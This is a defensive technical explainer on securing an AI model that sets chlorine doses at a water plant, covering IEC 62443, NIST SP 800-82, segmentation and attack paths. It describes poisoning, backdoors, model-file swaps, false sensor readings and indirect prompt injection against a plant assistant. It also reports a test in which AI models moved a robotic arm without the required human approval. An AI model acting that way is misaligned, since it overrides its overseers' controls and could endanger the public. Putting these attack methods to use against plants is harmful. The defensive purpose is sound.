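# Securing industrial control systems that have an AI supervisor: segmentation, access control and confidence gating under IEC 62443 and NIST SP 800-82

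## What an AI supervisor does and which frameworks govern its security

Waterworks, refineries, power stations and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Sensors measure a flow or a temperature, and controllers compare each reading with a target, called a setpoint, and adjust pumps and valves until the two match. Usually an operator chooses the setpoints, or an engineer fixes a formula for them in advance. Some plants now give that work to an AI supervisor, a learned model that recommends setpoints or writes them directly to the control system.

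An AI supervisor can weigh many measurements at once and adjust the plant more often than a busy operator would. It also gives attackers a new way in, because anyone who can alter the model, its inputs or its output can change how the plant runs while every controller works as intended. The two main security frameworks for control systems are IEC 62443, an international family of standards, and SP 800-82, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both cover control systems in general, so an owner who installs an AI supervisor has to work out how they apply to it.

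### A chlorine dosing station

The example here is a hypothetical drinking-water plant, and all its numbers are illustrative. The plant adds chlorine to kill microbes before the water reaches the town. Too little chlorine leaves pathogens alive, and too much makes the water harmful to drink. The right dose changes from day to day because warm or cloudy water uses up chlorine faster.

A model reads two chlorine analysers, the water flow, the temperature and the turbidity (cloudiness). Every five minutes it writes a new dose, in milligrams of chlorine per litre of water. A controller multiplies that dose by the flow to find how fast the pump must feed chlorine:

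chlorine feed (g/h) = dose (mg/L) × flow (m³/h)

One milligram per litre is one gram per cubic metre, so at the normal dose of 1.6 mg/L and a flow of 500 m³/h, the pump feeds 800 grams of chlorine an hour. If the flow rises to 600 m³/h, the controller raises the feed to 960 grams an hour without waiting for the model's next dose. The permitted dose is 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L. A separate trip with its own sensor stops the pump if the chlorine in the treated water crosses a hard limit.

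The controller that multiplies dose by flow belongs to the regulatory layer, which consists of fast controllers that hold measured quantities at their targets. The model belongs to the slower supervisory layer, which chooses those targets. The trip is a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when a hard limit is crossed. It shares as little as possible with the other two so that one fault or one intruder cannot disable everything at once. At this station, the trip stops the pump, which ends an overdose but cannot correct too little chlorine. If false readings lead the model to set the dose to 1.0 mg/L on a day when the water needs 2.0, the trip does not activate.

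Engineers use the Purdue model to describe where equipment sits on the network, in levels that run from the machinery up to the business offices. The table below adds the dosing station's equipment to the version of the model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies.

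| Purdue level | What sits there | At the dosing station |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Analysers, flow, temperature and turbidity meters, dosing pump |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | The controller that multiplies dose by flow |
| 2, local supervisory | Operator screens and control software for one process | The operator's screen for chlorine dosing |
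| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), production management | The historian for the whole waterworks |
| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business and corporate systems | Billing, email, reports to management |

The regulatory layer is mostly at level 1 and the supervisory layer at levels 2 and 3. The safety trip is best shown outside these levels, with its own connection to the pump. An AI supervisor does a level 2 or level 3 job, but this doesn't determine which computer it runs on. An owner might put it on a server in the pump house or rent it from a vendor's cloud, and choosing its network zone is a separate design decision.

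### How much the model may do alone

An AI supervisor's authority is the range, speed and kind of change it may make without approval. At the lowest grade, it only gives advice and has no authority to make changes. The model displays a suggested dose, and the operator decides whether to follow it and enters a setpoint.

At the next grade, the model prepares the change, and the control system holds the new dose until an operator presses "accept". The model still has no formal authority, but its computer now has a path to the controller. The plant depends on the operator's attention and on the software that holds the dose back until the operator decides.

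At the highest grade of autonomy, the model can write any setpoint within fixed limits on its own, and only a change beyond those limits needs a person's approval.

The dosing station runs at this highest grade. It doses every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and an operator who had to approve every dose would probably end up pressing "accept" out of habit. The practical argument for letting the model act alone within limits is that a limit in the controller doesn't depend on an operator's attention. The limits also bound the damage the model can do. It can raise the chlorine feed by at most 56 percent above normal, to 2.5 mg/L, or cut it by at most 37.5 percent, to 1.0 mg/L, provided that something other than the model enforces the range.

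Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report from a 2026 conference, describes how ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, took a working plant through a similar progression. At one distillation column in the company's Yokkaichi plant, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as they could. Conventional controllers had not fully solved the problem. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa built a simulator from plant data and trained a model on it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a score. Engineers trained the model further whenever they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear.

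For the next six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This arrangement was the second grade by procedure but still the first by wiring, because the model's output could reach a valve only if an operator entered it. An attacker cares about the wiring, so an owner who claims the protection of "a human in the loop" should be able to say whether they mean the procedure or the wiring.

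The next stage was closed-loop control, in which the model set the valves itself within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the model off and return to conventional control. According to Yokogawa (2023), the first unbroken run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the two companies announced the system's formal adoption on 30 March 2023. At the 2026 conference, Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, reported that the system had operated for more than four years without model-related problems.

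All of this comes from the vendor, its customer and a trade magazine whose coverage the vendor sponsored. The best-known figure, about 40 percent less steam, is relative to people turning valves by hand, and a better conventional controller might have captured part of the saving. Neither account describes a test against a deliberate attacker. Four years of steady running is good evidence that a model can cope with the seasons, a varying feedstock and routine maintenance, but not that it can cope with someone deliberately feeding it false readings.

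The Yokkaichi model also controls its plant more directly than the dosing model does. It sets two valves itself, so it also does the regulatory layer's work for those valves. The dosing model writes only a setpoint, and the pump is run by a controller simple enough for an engineer to check line by line.

### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for securing industrial automation and control systems. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for automation engineers, develops them with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes them. Five parts of the family matter most for an AI supervisor.

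Part 2-1 is for the plant's owner and covers the security programme, including policies, staff duties, patching, backups and what to do after an incident. Part 3-2 covers the risk assessment that comes before design. The owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of assets with common security requirements, and identifies the conduits, which are the controlled communication paths between them. For each zone and conduit, the owner then decides how strong an attacker it must withstand. Part 3-3 translates that decision into technical requirements for the whole system.

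The remaining two parts are for suppliers. Part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops products, including threat modelling, secure coding and the handling of reported flaws. Part 4-2 covers what a single product, such as a controller or a server application, must be able to do. At the dosing station, the companies that sell the model and the controller are both suppliers, so the waterworks can ask each for evidence under these two parts.

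Part 3-3 sorts its technical requirements under seven headings, the foundational requirements:

1. Identification and authentication control: people, programs and devices prove who or what they are.
2. Use control: each of them can do only what its role allows.
3. System integrity: nobody can alter software, data or messages without detection.
4. Data confidentiality: outsiders cannot read what they have no business reading.
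5. Restricted data flow: traffic crosses between zones only through the conduits.
6. Timely response to events: the system keeps logs, and the right people see them in time.
7. Resource availability: essential functions survive an attack or a failure, and staff can restore the rest.

These headings contain 51 numbered system requirements (SRs). The first digit gives the heading, so SR 5.1, on network segmentation, is the first requirement under restricted data flow. The second and third headings matter most for a chlorine dose, because a stranger who changed the dose could hurt a great many people, while one who only learned that the works was dosing at 1.6 mg/L this morning would hurt few.

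How much of each requirement applies depends on the zone's security level (SL), a grade from 1 to 4 based on the kind of attacker the zone must withstand. SL 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, such as an employee opening the wrong screen and changing a value. SL 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple tools, few resources and general computer skills. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specific knowledge of control systems. SL 4 adds extended resources and strong motivation, which in practice suggests states and groups working for them.

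SR 1.1, the requirement to identify human users, shows how requirements become stricter with each security level (SL). At SL 1, the system must identify and authenticate its users, and a shared account can be enough. SL 2 adds a unique identity for each person. SL 3 adds a second factor, such as a code from a token, for anyone who connects over an untrusted network, and SL 4 requires it on every network.

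Engineers use the same scale in three ways. The target level is what the owner decides a zone needs, the capability level is what a product can deliver when configured properly, and the achieved level is what the installed plant has. If a waterworks buys a controller with an SL 3 capability but leaves the factory password in place, its achieved level will be below 3. Levels can also differ between headings, so the dosing zone might have a target of 3 for system integrity and 1 for confidentiality.

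The first edition of Part 3-3, published in 2013, contains no requirement written for a learned model. Its requirements apply to the AI supervisor as they would to any other software with an account, a host computer and a place in a zone. Most of what protects the controller also protects the model, but there is a gap where a model differs from other software. The seven headings deal much more with who sent a reading than with whether it is true. A fully authenticated message from a healthy analyser in the right zone can still carry a false reading because the sensor has fouled or somebody has tampered with the water sample.

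Owners and suppliers must follow IEC 62443 only if they have agreed to it in a contract or their national regulator's rules require it. Large buyers often demand it in tenders, which is why suppliers pay for certificates.

### NIST SP 800-82

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the current Revision 3 of SP 800-82, describes the common kinds of control system, the threats to them and the recommended countermeasures. It puts safety first, and integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality. The incidents it warns of include unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, and inaccurate information that reaches operators and either hides such a change or provokes the wrong reaction. In a plant with an AI supervisor, the same false information can also cause the model to respond wrongly, and the model reacts within five minutes.

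The closest thing to a checklist in SP 800-82 is its overlay of SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems of every kind. Many of those controls suit an office better than a pump house. For example, locking a screen after ten idle minutes is sensible on a laptop but dangerous on the screen an operator needs to stop a chlorine pump. The overlay adjusts the catalogue for OT and gives three baselines, for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. A station that could make a town's residents ill would presumably count as high impact.

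IEC 62443 therefore grades protection by the strength of the attacker, while SP 800-82 grades it by the harm if protection fails. The difference is smaller in practice, because an owner who works through Part 3-2 of IEC 62443 also considers consequences before choosing a target level. The texts also overlap, and in SP 800-82 Stouffer and colleagues thank ISA for permission to use portions of its 62443 standards. But the owner of a waterworks with a "high" baseline under SP 800-82 cannot assume that it needs SL 4 under IEC 62443.

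NIST wrote SP 800-82 under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires federal agencies to protect their information systems. Agencies must choose controls from SP 800-53, and the overlay in SP 800-82 shows them how to do this for OT. These rules do not cover national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems decide otherwise. Organizations outside the federal government, such as private companies and towns, may use the guide voluntarily. A US town that owned the dosing station would follow SP 800-82 by choice, but its contracts would require it to follow IEC 62443.

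Some people in the industry think this leaves too much to choice, even inside government. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition asked CISA in October for a directive setting baseline standards for OT owned by federal agencies. The coalition pointed to recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices involved should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, or shared a network with other systems. Equipment like that would need ordinary protections before an AI supervisor was added. Mimoso, in *Tatyana Bolton on IEC 62443 as a Global OT Security Standard*, describes a partnership that the coalition announced on 25 August with ISA, the body behind IEC 62443.

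Revision 3 remains the current edition until NIST finishes its replacement. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened the revision on 22 January. It proposed new or expanded guidance on several technologies, including artificial intelligence and machine learning, and proposed moving the overlay into a separate document. The initial public draft of Revision 4 has since appeared, and NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a bulletin of 21 September, invited comments until 30 November. The main updates listed in the bulletin include water and wastewater systems, cloud convergence, network monitoring and zero trust (an approach in which no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network), but AI is not among them.

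NIST is also addressing the subject through its work on AI. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a profile of NIST's AI risk framework for critical infrastructure, including OT, and NIST has been drafting SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems.

### The joint guidance

The source of the Purdue table, usually called the joint guidance, is the document that deals most directly with AI in control systems. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote it with the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on 3 December 2025. It covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents, and the agencies say owners may also apply it to older statistical models and rule-based automation.

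Its advice falls under four principles. The first is to understand AI: its particular risks, how to build a secure system, and what staff need to learn to keep the skill of running the plant by hand. The second is to consider whether AI suits the job. The agencies want owners to check whether an established technology would do before they turn to a model, and ENEOS chose its distillation column in much the same way. Sakura's team left conventional controllers alone where they already worked well. This principle also covers the plant's data, the role of vendors and the difficulty of fitting a model to old equipment.

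The third principle, governance and assurance, covers clear responsibility for the AI system, thorough testing, and its inclusion in the plant's existing security framework. The last is oversight and failsafes, which means owners should monitor the system, plan for incidents that involve it, and keep a way to return to traditional automation or manual control.

The agencies "encourage" owners to act on the principles but do not require it, and they set no levels or numbered requirements that an auditor could test a plant against. An owner who wants testable requirements still has to use IEC 62443 or the SP 800-53 overlay. The joint guidance adds a list of problems particular to models, such as drift (a model growing less accurate as the plant changes), decisions that nobody can explain afterwards, and operators who miss a danger because the model failed to detect it.

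The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, for reasons of safety and delay, and they write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their examples of AI at the lower Purdue levels are mostly models that detect unusual readings, predict when a machine will need maintenance, or make recommendations to an operator. The example closest to control is a small model inside a controller that balances loads or maintains a known safe state. None of the examples includes a model that chooses setpoints for a whole process.

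The dosing station's model is not a language model, and the trip makes the safety decision. But the model writes 288 doses a day without anyone's approval. "Limit" is a weaker word than "forbid", and a range of 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L is arguably a limit. Still, an owner who runs a plant this way has gone further than the agencies' own examples and should expect to have to justify it.

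## How an attack can reach the plant through the model

An attacker who wants to change a town's chlorine dose can break into the controller and rewrite its program. If an AI supervisor sets the dose, the attacker can instead tamper with something the model depends on, so that the model sends the unaltered controller a harmful setting.

An attack through the model is harder to catch than an ordinary intrusion because the command is genuine. The controller at the dosing station accepts a new dose if it comes from the model's account, over the expected connection and in the right format. If false readings lead the model to write 2.5 mg/L when the water needs 1.6, the command still meets all three conditions. The model is authenticated and authorised to set the dose, and nobody has altered the message on the way. An ordinary intruder usually leaves traces that security software can find, such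 as a login from an unfamiliar address or a change to the controller's program. Here the only sign of trouble is a dose that doesn't suit the water, which ordinary security software can't judge.

An attacker can reach the plant through the model in seven ways. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, names five of them. The other two, a compromised server and stolen credentials, are familiar types of intrusion, used here to reach the model.

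### False readings and altered records

To feed the model false readings, an attacker must control something that determines what the sensors report, such as an analyser's settings, the link that carries its signal, or the water sample itself. The model then responds in a way that would be appropriate if the readings were true.

The nearest term in NIST's taxonomy is evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a model in use to get a wrong output. In the textbook case, changing a few pixels makes the model misidentify a photograph that a person still recognises. A false chlorine reading is different because the model has made no mistake that better training could fix. A careful operator who saw the same low readings would also raise the dose. The defence has to come from outside the model, through independent measurements that contradict the false readings and controller limits that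 cap the dose.

An attacker can also reach the model less directly, by altering records in the historian. This requires write access to the historian or control of a program that has it. If the model looks at the past day's chlorine consumption before it chooses a dose, altered records affect it at once, much as false readings would. If engineers use the historian only to retrain the model, the changes have no effect until the next training run, which may be months later. A firewall rule that lets the historian receive data only from known sources would block many such changes. Comparing stored values with live ones would expose others, as long as the attacker controls only the database.

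### Poisoned training data and replaced model files

Poisoning is NIST's term for corrupting a model through its training. The attacker must be able to change the training data, whether in the historian, the vendor's copy or a spreadsheet of laboratory results. They don't need access to the plant when the harm occurs.

An attacker could edit a year of the waterworks' records so that cloudy water seems to need less chlorine than it does. A model trained on those records would dose correctly on clear days but too low after storms, when the water is likely to need chlorine most. The model would pass if the vendor tested it on a held-back part of the same records, because that part contains the same false pattern. A backdoor is a narrower kind of data poisoning, in which the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs.

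Testing the model on independently collected data could catch the fault before installation. After installation, neither the range limit nor the trip stops a dose that is permitted but too low for the day's water. Only a trustworthy measurement of the treated water would show the problem.

An attacker can also replace the finished model instead of interfering with its training. A trained model is a file, and anyone who can write to the folder that holds it, or to the vendor's update channel, can substitute another. NIST's taxonomy calls this kind of direct tampering model poisoning. The new model runs under the old model's identity and can follow any policy the attacker chooses, including one that doses correctly until a set date. A digital signature would reveal a swap made at the plant, but not a file that an intruder altered before the vendor signed it. If the malicious file is installed,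 the plant depends on the same limits and measurements that protect it against poisoned data.

A compromised AI supplier can also create a shared weakness in otherwise unrelated organisations, according to *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. If 40 towns rented the same dosing model, one bad update could reach all of them.

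### Hostile text

The dosing model takes only numbers as input, so an attacker cannot manipulate it with text. But a waterworks might also install an assistant built on a large language model to read maintenance tickets, shift logs and supplier notices and advise the operators. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so an attacker can plant a sentence in a maintenance ticket that the model treats as an instruction. NIST's taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection.

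To start, an attacker only needs a way to get text into a document that the assistant will read. An email or a support ticket might be enough.

Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. A transmission operator's assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor advisories, and an adversary corrupts one of those sources. The assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator with incomplete information and little time accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. Other tools reuse the same false information, which delays recovery. The attack can work even if the assistant only gives advice, and checking that advice against the manual may not help because the manual may be the corrupted source.

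Still, an owner can limit the damage by ensuring that neither the assistant nor any program that reads its output can change a setpoint. The planted instruction can then only produce bad advice on a screen. This works only for assistants the owner knows about, and Thapa and colleagues also warn of "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval for troubleshooting or writing code.

### The model's server and its credentials

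An attacker with administrator rights on the model's server can change the inputs before the model reads them. They can also bypass the model by changing its dose afterwards, or by switching it off and writing doses themselves. Everything the server sends carries the model's identity, so a dose of 2.5 mg/L would appear to come from the model even if the model had calculated 1.6 mg/L.

Network boundaries can make the server hard to reach. If they fail, the next defence is a command check, which every proposed setpoint must pass before it reaches the controller. The check has to run on a different machine, because an intruder who controls the server could otherwise turn it off.

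An attacker who steals the password or key that the model uses to log on to the control system can send doses from another computer while the real model carries on as usual. This is the only path where an identity check can still help much, because the attacker is using a valid account from the wrong machine. A firewall that accepts the model's account only from the model's server would refuse the command. An engineer's credentials would be more useful to an attacker if they allowed changes to the model's limits, since the attacker could widen the range first and tamper with the readings later.

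### When both analysers read low

This example follows false readings through the whole station, again with illustrative numbers. Treated water should leave the works with 0.8 mg/L of chlorine remaining. Today the water uses up another 0.8 mg/L during treatment, so the normal dose of 1.6 mg/L is right. The trip stops the pump if the remaining chlorine exceeds 4.0 mg/L.

Suppose the model raises the dose by half of any shortfall it reads, though a real model would not follow such a simple rule, and that each change takes full effect before the next. If an attacker freezes both analysers at 0.2 mg/L, the model keeps reading a shortfall of 0.6 mg/L and raises the dose by 0.3 mg/L every five minutes.

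| Minutes after the readings freeze | Both analysers read (mg/L) | Dose the model writes (mg/L) | Chlorine feed (g/h) | Chlorine really left in the water (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.6 (unchanged) | 800 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 950 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1,100 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1,250 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1,250 | 1.7 |

Every device in the chain works. The analysers send properly formed messages, the model logs on with its own account, and the controller multiplies the dose by the flow. A low-chlorine alarm probably sounds in the control room, but it prompts the operators to add chlorine, which the model is already doing.

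After 15 minutes the dose reaches the top of its permitted range and stays there. The water then contains about twice the usual chlorine, well below the trip's limit. If nothing enforced the range, the dose would reach 4.9 mg/L after 55 minutes, and the trip would stop the pump. After that, the water would get no chlorine until somebody restarted the dosing.

A patient attacker would avoid the frozen reading, which looks odd on a graph, and could instead make both analysers read 0.6 mg/L below the true value. The model would then raise the dose to 2.2 mg/L, at which point the false reading returns to 0.8 mg/L. The operator's screen would show the plant exactly on target, and comparing the two analysers would not reveal the error because their readings agree.

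Readings that are too high are more dangerous. If both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high, the dose settles at 1.0 mg/L, the bottom of the permitted range, and leaves only 0.2 mg/L in the water. Every command stays within its limits, and nothing triggers the trip.

The trip's separate sensor measures the true chlorine level throughout, but at this station only the trip uses it. A hand sample would also reveal the true level, if somebody took one in time.

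### What attackers could do in laboratory tests

Most of the laboratory evidence from 2026 is about attackers using AI rather than attacking it. This evidence helps an owner judge how long an intruder would need to reach the server, the credentials or the sensors, but it doesn't measure how easily anyone could deceive an AI supervisor.

*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of AI models by Booz Allen, a US defence and technology contractor. The company built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant's network in its laboratory, with hundreds of office and OT devices, real controllers, sensors, a motor drive, a robotic arm and the software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. The equipment was arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory. The testers told the models where the subnets began and ended, but gave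 them no engineering documents, code or guidance on OT.

The models met all eight attack objectives set by Booz Allen. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working exploits and moved into the production systems. In the last test they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it, though the rules required a person to approve any physical action first. One run went from a breach of the outer perimeter to action inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The dosing model would have written three doses in that time.

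In the test of the operators' software, one gateway had open, authenticated connections to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. An intruder on that gateway could have sent real commands without logging on to each device separately, while the operators' screens showed false information. A server that runs an AI supervisor for a whole waterworks could easily end up with the same open connections, so the finding bears directly on where to put the supervisor.

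Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models or raised warnings. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start the motor. The models often got around these obstacles, but they relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which a skilled engineer could also have used. Their advantage was speed, as one run combined work that would have taken several specialists days.

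The eight-out-of-eight result counts goals reached, not the success rate over many attempts. Booz Allen also sells cyber defence. It publishes a separate ranking of AI models by their ability to attack a different test network. In one edition, it reported that Claude Opus 5 took full administrative control of that network in every attempt. In the same edition, the best attack-execution score for a Chinese model rose from 47 to 70, against 86 for the leading US model, so an owner shouldn't rely on one country's or one company's safeguards to keep this ability from attackers.

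Defenders can gain the same speed by using AI. Anthropic reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude to reconstruct attacks on a physical test model of a water-treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks.

An intruder who reaches a controller may still fail to harm the process it runs. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents with network access to real controllers achieved a lasting harmful effect on a simulated process in just under a third of their runs. An AI supervisor might make it easier for an intruder to get from access to harm, since its server already has a working connection and its setpoint moves the process by design.

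### What attackers have done to real plants

The attacks on real plants in 2026 were mostly cruder than the laboratory tests. At the end of July, intruders attacked controllers that water utilities had left exposed to the internet. Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, reported more than 30 affected community water systems in Minnesota over two days. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) cites reports from utilities in at least seven states. The attackers changed the devices' passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some utilities lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and some had flooding.

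CISA (2026) added that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It warned that even well-run utilities might have undocumented cellular modems installed by a vendor or integrator. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) gives the agency's July count as more than 100 exposed systems. The danger of a shared supplier also applies to ordinary controllers. The FBI noted that contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims, which may have let attackers repeat one success at the next customer.

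A quieter campaign came closer to an attack through false information. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies, describes attackers who altered controller programs and the data on operators' screens. Their changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state with no warning to staff. At one site, they loaded a program that kept the logic for downstream equipment running but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits.

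The altered data those attackers used to deceive people would also have deceived an AI supervisor. The case also shows a weakness in the usual advice to put the model's limits in the controller, because a limit of 2.5 mg/L protects the town only while nobody can rewrite the program that contains it.

Criminals have used AI in at least one intrusion that came near a water system. Pogorelec describes a case, reported by the industrial security company Dragos in May, in which an attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management interface as a way towards OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

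None of these accounts describes an attack through an AI supervisor. One likely reason is that attackers didn't need one while they could reach controllers directly from the internet. As owners close that route, attackers have more reason to go through the model. Such an attack might also go unrecognised, because a utility whose model set a bad dose could reasonably attribute it to model error.

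## Network segmentation: where the model runs and what may reach it

Most attacks through the model start with a connection to something it depends on, such as its server, the historian, an analyser's settings or the vendor's update channel. Network segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them, so an intruder in one part can't easily move to another. At the dosing station, the owner has to decide which equipment shares a zone with the model and which messages may enter or leave that zone.

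### Dividing the station into zones and conduits

Part 3-2 of IEC 62443 (IEC, 2020) requires an owner to define the system, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each and set its target security level, and document the resulting security requirements. The scores in this example, like the station's other numbers, are illustrative.

The owner first draws a perimeter around the system and lists every access point. The link that sends the station's reports to the office is obvious. Others are easier to forget, such as the laptop an engineer plugs into the controller twice a year or a cellular modem that a contractor left behind. An AI supervisor adds the channel through which the vendor delivers new versions of the model. That channel belongs on the list even if the vendor uses it only four times a year, because a new model file can change the dose, just as a direct connection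 to the controller can.

Next, the owner estimates the worst outcome an attacker could cause if no protection worked. Here, that outcome is too little chlorine for a whole town, because the trip can stop the pump but can't add chlorine. The owner scores this consequence as 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

The owner then divides the system into zones. Part 3-2 requires owners to separate control equipment from business systems, and safety equipment from everything else. If they can't separate the safety equipment, they must treat the whole zone as safety-related. Part 3-2 also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, for devices that connect only temporarily, and for devices that connect from outside networks. The last recommendation matters most for an AI supervisor. If the vendor logs on remotely to maintain the model, the owner has good reason to keep the model's server out of the zone that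 holds the operator's screen.

| Zone | What it contains | What crosses its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing control | Controller, operator's screen, pump, both analysers, the other meters | Readings out, dose setpoint in |
| Safety trip | The trip and its own chlorine sensor | Nothing on the network, only a dedicated wire to the pump |
| AI supervisor | The model's server | Readings and model updates in, dose setpoint out |
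| Site operations | Historian | Readings in, reports out |
| Buffer network | Copies of reports, new model files awaiting inspection | Reports out to the office, files in from the vendor |

Engineers usually call the buffer network a demilitarised zone, or DMZ. The plant and the office exchange files through it and never connect directly.

If the worst case exceeds what the owner can tolerate, as it does here, each zone and conduit needs a detailed assessment. One threat is an intruder on the model's server who writes a dose that is too low. The owner multiplies consequence by likelihood and tolerates a score of up to 6. With no protection, the consequence is 5 and the likelihood is 4, so the score is 20. Passwords and a firewall at the office boundary reduce the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10, still too high. The controller's range limit doesn't lower the consequence, because a dose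 of 1.0 mg/L is within the range and can still be far too little. The owner therefore has to make the server harder to reach. The owner estimates that putting the server in its own zone, with no route from the office and no standing connection for the vendor, reduces the likelihood to 1 and the score to 5.

These scores are calculated from opinions, and another assessor might well give the last likelihood a 2. The exercise is still useful because it shows that the range limit, a popular protection, does nothing against this threat.

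After setting the target levels, the owner documents the zones, the requirements and the assumptions behind them. The managers accountable for the process must then approve the results. At a waterworks, these are the people responsible for the water, and approval from the model's vendor or the IT department alone is not enough. The document they sign should list separately the assumption that the analysers' readings are correct.

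### A target level for each heading

A zone's security level can differ between the seven headings, and Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* (2022), a white paper from the network equipment maker, includes a level 0 for headings that need no particular protection. Engineers write the seven levels as a vector, a row of numbers in the fixed order of the headings. For the dosing control zone, the target might be:

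SL-T(dosing control) = {3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3}

"SL-T" stands for target security level. The third number is the target for system integrity and the fourth is for data confidentiality. The table below gives example targets for three of the station's zones.

| Heading | Dosing control | AI supervisor | Site operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Use control | 3 | 3 | 2 |
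| System integrity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Resource availability | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The AI supervisor's zone has the same targets as dosing control except for lower availability, because the station can run for a day without its model but not without its controller. Site operations has modest targets except for integrity, which is set at 3 because engineers retrain the model on the historian's records.

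A single "SL 3" for the dosing zone would also require level 3 confidentiality. The owner might then encrypt traffic that doesn't need to be confidential, and SP 800-82 warns that encryption adds delay, can be unsuitable for some OT devices and can prevent monitoring tools from inspecting network traffic. The vector also makes shortfalls easier to find. If the installed zone achieves {3, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 3}, the shortfall is in system integrity, the third value.

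Security levels specify how strong an attacker a system should resist. They do not measure how well the model works or cover model errors that no attacker caused. An AI supervisor's server marked "SL 3" on a drawing could still run a model that underdoses after every storm. Engineers who know functional safety may misread security levels as a measure of reliability, because safety integrity levels correspond to a probability of failure.

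### Four places for the model

The table compares four places where the owner could run a model that writes doses itself. The delays are illustrative and assume that software copies new data every ten seconds across a boundary inside the plant and every minute across the boundary of the buffer network.

| Place | Conduits it needs | Longest added delay | What an intruder on the model's server can reach |
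|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the supervisory servers | Updates in | Under 1 second | The operators' screens and every controller those servers command |
| In its own zone | Readings and updates in, doses out | 20 seconds | The dose setpoint |
| In the buffer network | Readings out of the plant, doses back into it, updates in | 2 minutes | The dose setpoint and the traffic between plant and office |
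| In a vendor's cloud | The same, plus an internet link | 2 minutes, or hours if the link fails | The dose setpoint at every plant the vendor serves |

Putting the model beside the supervisory servers is the easiest choice, because the readings are already there and nobody has to configure a firewall. It is probably also the most common choice when a control-system vendor sells the model as an add-on. But as Stouffer and colleagues note, boundary devices between zones don't stop an intruder from moving within a zone. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, one supervisory gateway had open connections to 14 devices, and a model on the same network would be one step away from all of them.

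The boundary can also be weaker than it looks on a drawing. IEC (2025) describes plants where one physical computer hosts several virtual machines that do the work of different Purdue levels. If the model and the operators' software share such a computer, only the software that runs the virtual machines separates them.

Putting the model in its own zone requires more equipment and more maintenance, since someone must keep the list of permitted messages up to date, but it lets the owner limit an intruder on the server to a single setpoint. The 20-second delay hardly matters when the model changes the dose every five minutes.

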